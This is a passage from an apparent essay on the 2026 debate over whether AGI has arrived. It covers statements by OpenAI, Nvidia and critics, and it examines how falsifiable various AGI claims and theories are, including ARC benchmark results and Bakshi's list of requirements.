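A penalty for imbalance is reasonable if a weak ability limits the others, which is an empirical question. As evidence, Fourati notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were about 10% or 18% depending on the version. But those percentages come from different scales, and a close match for one model may be a coincidence. Later models allow a better test. On Fourati's measure, a model that is perfect at everything except storing long-term memories gets only about 38%. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in July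 2026, so if it still stored no long-term memories, its two scores were far apart.

### September 2026

At a press briefing before Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). The term once had legal force because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft attached consequences to reaching AGI. When asked whether the company was formally declaring that it had reached AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

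Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote "AGI has arrived". According to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), he credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips. Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

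These statements differ a great deal in how exposed they are to evidence.

| Statement | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Huang: AGI has arrived | Nothing, because he gave no definition |
| Brockman: it is "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era has begun | No particular result, because he named no standard for the feeling |
| Brockman: the model before Astra, Astra or the next model will cross most people's AGI threshold | A survey after the next model in which most people say that none of the three is an AGI |
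| Walsh: an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't | Astra's success on every task in a list agreed beforehand |
| ARC Prize: a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness | A system that is an AGI by some other test and can't solve it |
| Marcus: Huang gave no definition | A definition in Huang's post |

Brockman's remark about thresholds in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* is the most testable thing he said on the subject. But it is a forecast about opinion, so Astra could fulfill it by impressing people. In the same interview, he acknowledged that OpenAI's founders had expected a moment that everyone agreed was AGI, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all".

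Walsh's prediction is hard to refute because it is an existential statement, but it is still a reasonable criticism of the claim he was responding to, that Astra matches all human cognitive capabilities. That claim is universal, so a single task that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't would refute it.

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It also believes that every AGI can solve the games under the Standard harness. If that is true, Astra, which scored 62.7%, is not an AGI. ARC Prize itself said only that it was not claiming Astra to be an AGI.

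Johnson's position is harder to defend. She doesn't believe that Astra has achieved AGI, arguing that no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But without a usable definition, nobody can judge that Astra falls short either, so her argument supports suspending judgment.

Huang had made a more testable claim in March, when he said "we've achieved AGI" in answer to a question about whether an AI could build a billion-dollar company. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he then loosened the test by remarking "you didn't say forever", so a company that soon collapsed would count. According to R&D World, he also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%. This concession sets a useful limit, because an AI-run company on Nvidia's scale would show that he had underestimated the agents. By September he had dropped the company test without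 replacing it.

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, responded by comparing Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed, including Turing's imitation game, the coffee test (a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen), and the employment test (a machine has to do the jobs people do for pay). The society found no generally accepted test for AGI. For the imitation game, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

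The comparison also raises the question of which system a claim is about. Within days of Huang's post, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. An internal model stronger than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra had formalized and checked it. The AGI Society points out that an ability shown across several systems doesn't necessarily belong to any one of them. The best results of different systems are enough to establish that "AI can now do this", but not the stronger claim that Astra can.

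### Why people disagree

One explanation is that AGI is a concept people will always argue about. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy, whose proper use people dispute endlessly without being confused, because the words express approval as well as describe things. Aguilera Briones argues that AGI only partly fits this idea. It fits in that calling something intelligent is partly praise, intelligence has many components, and people in the dispute know that they use the word differently. Gallie also required them to share an original example, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether they do. They probably do, since they all accept human beings as a case of general intelligence.

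Aguilera Briones examined the claim that current systems are AGIs because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance but failed under DeepMind's levels, the AGI score and Chollet's definition. There was too little evidence about jobs to judge it under the economic definition. One person chose the definitions and did the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the results illustrate the disagreement but do not measure it.

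Another possibility is that the term is merely vague, and that this has begun to matter. *Summits and Goalposts*, an essay on when critics may change their standards, quotes Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, to this effect. Around 2006, people used "AGI" to contrast an imagined general system with programs that did one thing, such as detecting credit card fraud, and a rough idea was enough for that. Toner thinks that today's best systems are "inside the fuzzy conceptual cloud", past some people's definitions and short of others', so the word no longer points in a useful direction.

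The third explanation is that people move the goalposts. Musser writes that the field used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after each success, including those at chess and Go. Forrester accuses Marcus of doing this. Marcus helped write the AGI score, but when he replied to Huang he used the ten tasks from his bet, some of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The accusation is weaker than it sounds, because the bet is older than the AGI score. It is fair to ask Marcus which of the two he regards as the standard, but he didn't invent the harder one after seeing Astra. People can also lower the standard, as Huang did between March and September.

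These explanations lead to different predictions, so evidence could help us choose among them. If AGI is only vague, the arguments should fade once some system clearly satisfies all five definitions, just as nobody argues about whether a man seven feet tall is tall. If it is essentially contested, the arguments should continue even then. Researchers could test the explanations before such a system exists by describing 30 imaginary systems, from a pocket calculator to a machine that does everything a person can, and asking people every year which ones are AGIs. If the concept is only vague, people would agree about the systems at both ends and waver about those in the middle. If it is essentially contested, they would give firm but conflicting answers that reflected their values. If people are moving the goalposts, they would reject systems they had accepted a year earlier.

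Until someone runs such a survey, vagueness seems to best explain why the dispute intensified so much in 2026, when systems came close enough for the details to matter. It doesn't explain why people with precise definitions still disagree. They want to know different things, such as whether a machine can replace workers or whether it can learn as a person does. But this disagreement is less damaging than Gallie's phrase suggests. Someone who thinks the AGI score is a bad definition can still accept that GPT-5 got 57%, and can test any prediction the definition's supporters draw from that figure.

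It may be better to give up the word "intelligence". In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) recommend measuring "generality", a model's expected performance over a range of tasks, without assuming that some inner intelligence produces it. They found that models with higher ARC scores were not necessarily the ones people preferred in use. Their proposal is close to instrumentalism. It makes claims easier to test if someone specifies the range of tasks, but people who disagree about AGI will probably also disagree about which tasks to include.

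Dhar and colleagues also propose a formula for generality that gives a model a higher score when the tasks it solves are close together in difficulty. Under this formula, a system that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond is about 32 times as "general" as one that solves every task up to difficulty 10. The formula is therefore useful only alongside a measure of the difficulty of the tasks a system can solve.

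### When passing a test discredits the test

Critics who refuse to call a system an AGI after it passes a test often say that the test turned out to be a bad one. This can be a good reason. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, many people concluded that chess doesn't require general intelligence. They had evidence apart from the result itself. Deep Blue could do almost nothing else, not even play checkers, so it was a counterexample to the idea that only a general intelligence could play chess so well.

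A new case can also reveal a requirement that people already had without noticing. *Summits and Goalposts* describes a graduate seminar on whether a chatbot can be a friend. One student had friends known only through text and realized that these friendships included an unspoken assumption that they would meet if one of them came to the other's town. A human friend who visited without getting in touch would have hurt the student, so the assumption was not made up to exclude chatbots. The same check is available to critics of AI. If a critic says after a model's success that real reasoning requires something further, we can ask whether the critic would deny that a person who lacked it can reason.

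The essay separates good revisions from bad ones using Lakatos's distinction between progressive and degenerating research programs. It counts the ARC series as progressive because each new version specifies abilities that current systems are supposed to lack and provides a test for them. That is fair, but new tests alone don't make a program progressive. A designer who keeps looking for puzzles that the latest model can't solve will keep finding them for a long time, and each one shows only that the model has a weakness. ARC Prize took a larger risk when it predicted that the number of moves would continue to separate people from AI, and it reported that the prediction had failed.

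What a critic said before the test also matters. A critic can consistently hold that all AGIs would pass without holding that only AGIs would, and ARC Prize gave its warning about high scores before Astra's result. If a critic said beforehand that passing would prove AGI and found the test's faults only afterward, the result refuted the critic's prediction. The critic may still be right about the faults, but should admit that the prediction was wrong and say what result would be convincing next time.

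Likewise, believers in AGI should call a benchmark unfair after a system scores poorly only if they would have said the same after a high score.

### "Never" and "already"

Some philosophers think no system will ever pass a fair test of AGI. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is mathematically impossible. In their view, computers can only carry out mathematical models, human intelligence is the product of a complex system, and nobody can build an adequate model of such a system. They add that people live in a "non-ergodic" world, in which what happens over one history can differ from the average over all possible histories.

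They illustrate this with a repeated gamble that multiplies a player's wealth each round by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round, so almost every player eventually loses nearly all their wealth. Similarly, a model that has learned the regularities in past data is not guaranteed to succeed when the world changes.

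Landgrebe and Smith infer certain failure from the lack of a guarantee of success, which doesn't follow. People have no guarantee either, and they often cope with new situations. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can do this without preparation, but they need to explain why a machine with an incomplete model couldn't also do it well enough.

Landgrebe and Smith call their thesis "modal and universal", so a single AGI would refute it. They also concede that flaws in benchmarks don't support it. To make it testable, they would have to say which observable performance they would accept as general intelligence. They come close when they predict that machines will fail tests whose material is constantly renewed and kept out of training, because machines can't cope with sequences absent from their training data. Evidence already counts against this prediction. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge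 that models show lower but measurable performance on tests that resist contamination, and Astra learned games that ARC Prize had kept private. They could reply that those games are closed and orderly, unlike the world, but they should then describe the disorderly test that they expect every machine to fail.

At the other extreme, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says in Musser's article, "We got AGI when we started to have language." He treats generality and skill as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. A model has to learn a great deal about the world to predict the next word well, and people can then ask it to do almost anything. He therefore suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters language gains a much broader capacity.

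The claim about language can be tested, since a model that wrote fluently about everything but could do nothing else would refute it. People with brain damage can lose their language and still do mathematics, but Agüera y Arcas also says that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. Researchers could refute that by finding a part of a model whose removal destroyed its mathematics and left its language intact. The claim that AGI has arrived is much harder to refute, because on this definition a general system may do everything badly, so no number of wrong answers counts against the claim. Calling such a system an AGI therefore tells a customer very little about what to expect.

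Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues also argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI already has general intelligence. They pointed out that no individual person is perfect or can do everything, so it is unreasonable to demand either of a machine. This answers some bad objections, including any that treat one silly mistake as decisive. But if isolated failures don't count, people who say AGI is here should specify how many failures, and of what kind, would show that it isn't.

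Some doubts about Astra have the same weakness. Ben Goertzel, another AGI pioneer, told Musser that the model does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first claim can be checked, at least by him, but he gave no test for a creative spark.

### A theory of AGI with conditions for failure

In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) presents a skeptical theory of AGI and states how it could fail. Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. Bakshi argues that none of them reduces to another, so progress on one won't bring progress on the rest, and neither larger models nor any single new design can produce AGI. Bakshi derives five predictions from the theory and gives a result that would disconfirm each one.

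| Prediction | Disconfirming result |
|---|---|
| Progress in connecting words to things won't carry over to causal reasoning | Scores on the two correlate above 0.7 across at least ten model families within twelve months |
| Passing on culture and taking part in institutions go together more closely than either does with causal reasoning | Causal reasoning correlates just as strongly with passing on culture, across at least ten comparisons |
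| No single advance brings proportional gains in physical and formal tasks within one generation | One release improves on both, within a factor of two, without special training |
| Training objectives that reward honest cooperation improve coordination among agents | A comparable model with ordinary training does as well in at least five repeated evaluations |
| No single innovation meets several requirements at once | One innovation brings significant gains on three requirements, and two independent groups review the result |

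This is far more than most people on either side have offered, but setting a threshold is not enough to make a prediction a good test. General progress could easily push the correlation in the first row above 0.7, even if progress in one ability never caused progress in the other. Ten model families are also too few, because a sample of that size would show a correlation above 0.7 about one time in five even if the true correlation were 0.5. The third prediction has the opposite problem. If the mathematics benchmark is saturated, gains in robotics will look disproportionate whether or not the theory is right. The fourth prediction could fail for lack of data, because five evaluations may be too few to detect a real advantage in coordination.

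Bakshi also cites an episode from the ARC series as an example of progress that doesn't transfer. OpenAI's o3 scored about 87.5% on the original puzzles in December 2024, and similar models then scored roughly 20% or less on the harder ARC-AGI-2. But GPT-5.6 had nearly solved ARC-AGI-2 within about sixteen months of that benchmark's release. The episode is therefore just as consistent with progress that transfers slowly.

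Two of Bakshi's provisions could protect the theory from falsification. The named benchmarks are only examples, and others of "comparable difficulty" may replace them. This is sensible because benchmarks become less useful over time, but it lets a defender reject a result by calling the replacement too easy. Bakshi also expects some of the 23 requirements to turn out to be versions of one another. If scores on two of them rose together, a defender could merge the two and keep the theory with 22. To prevent these defenses, Bakshi would have to choose the replacement benchmarks before anyone runs them and state how many mergers would falsify the theory.
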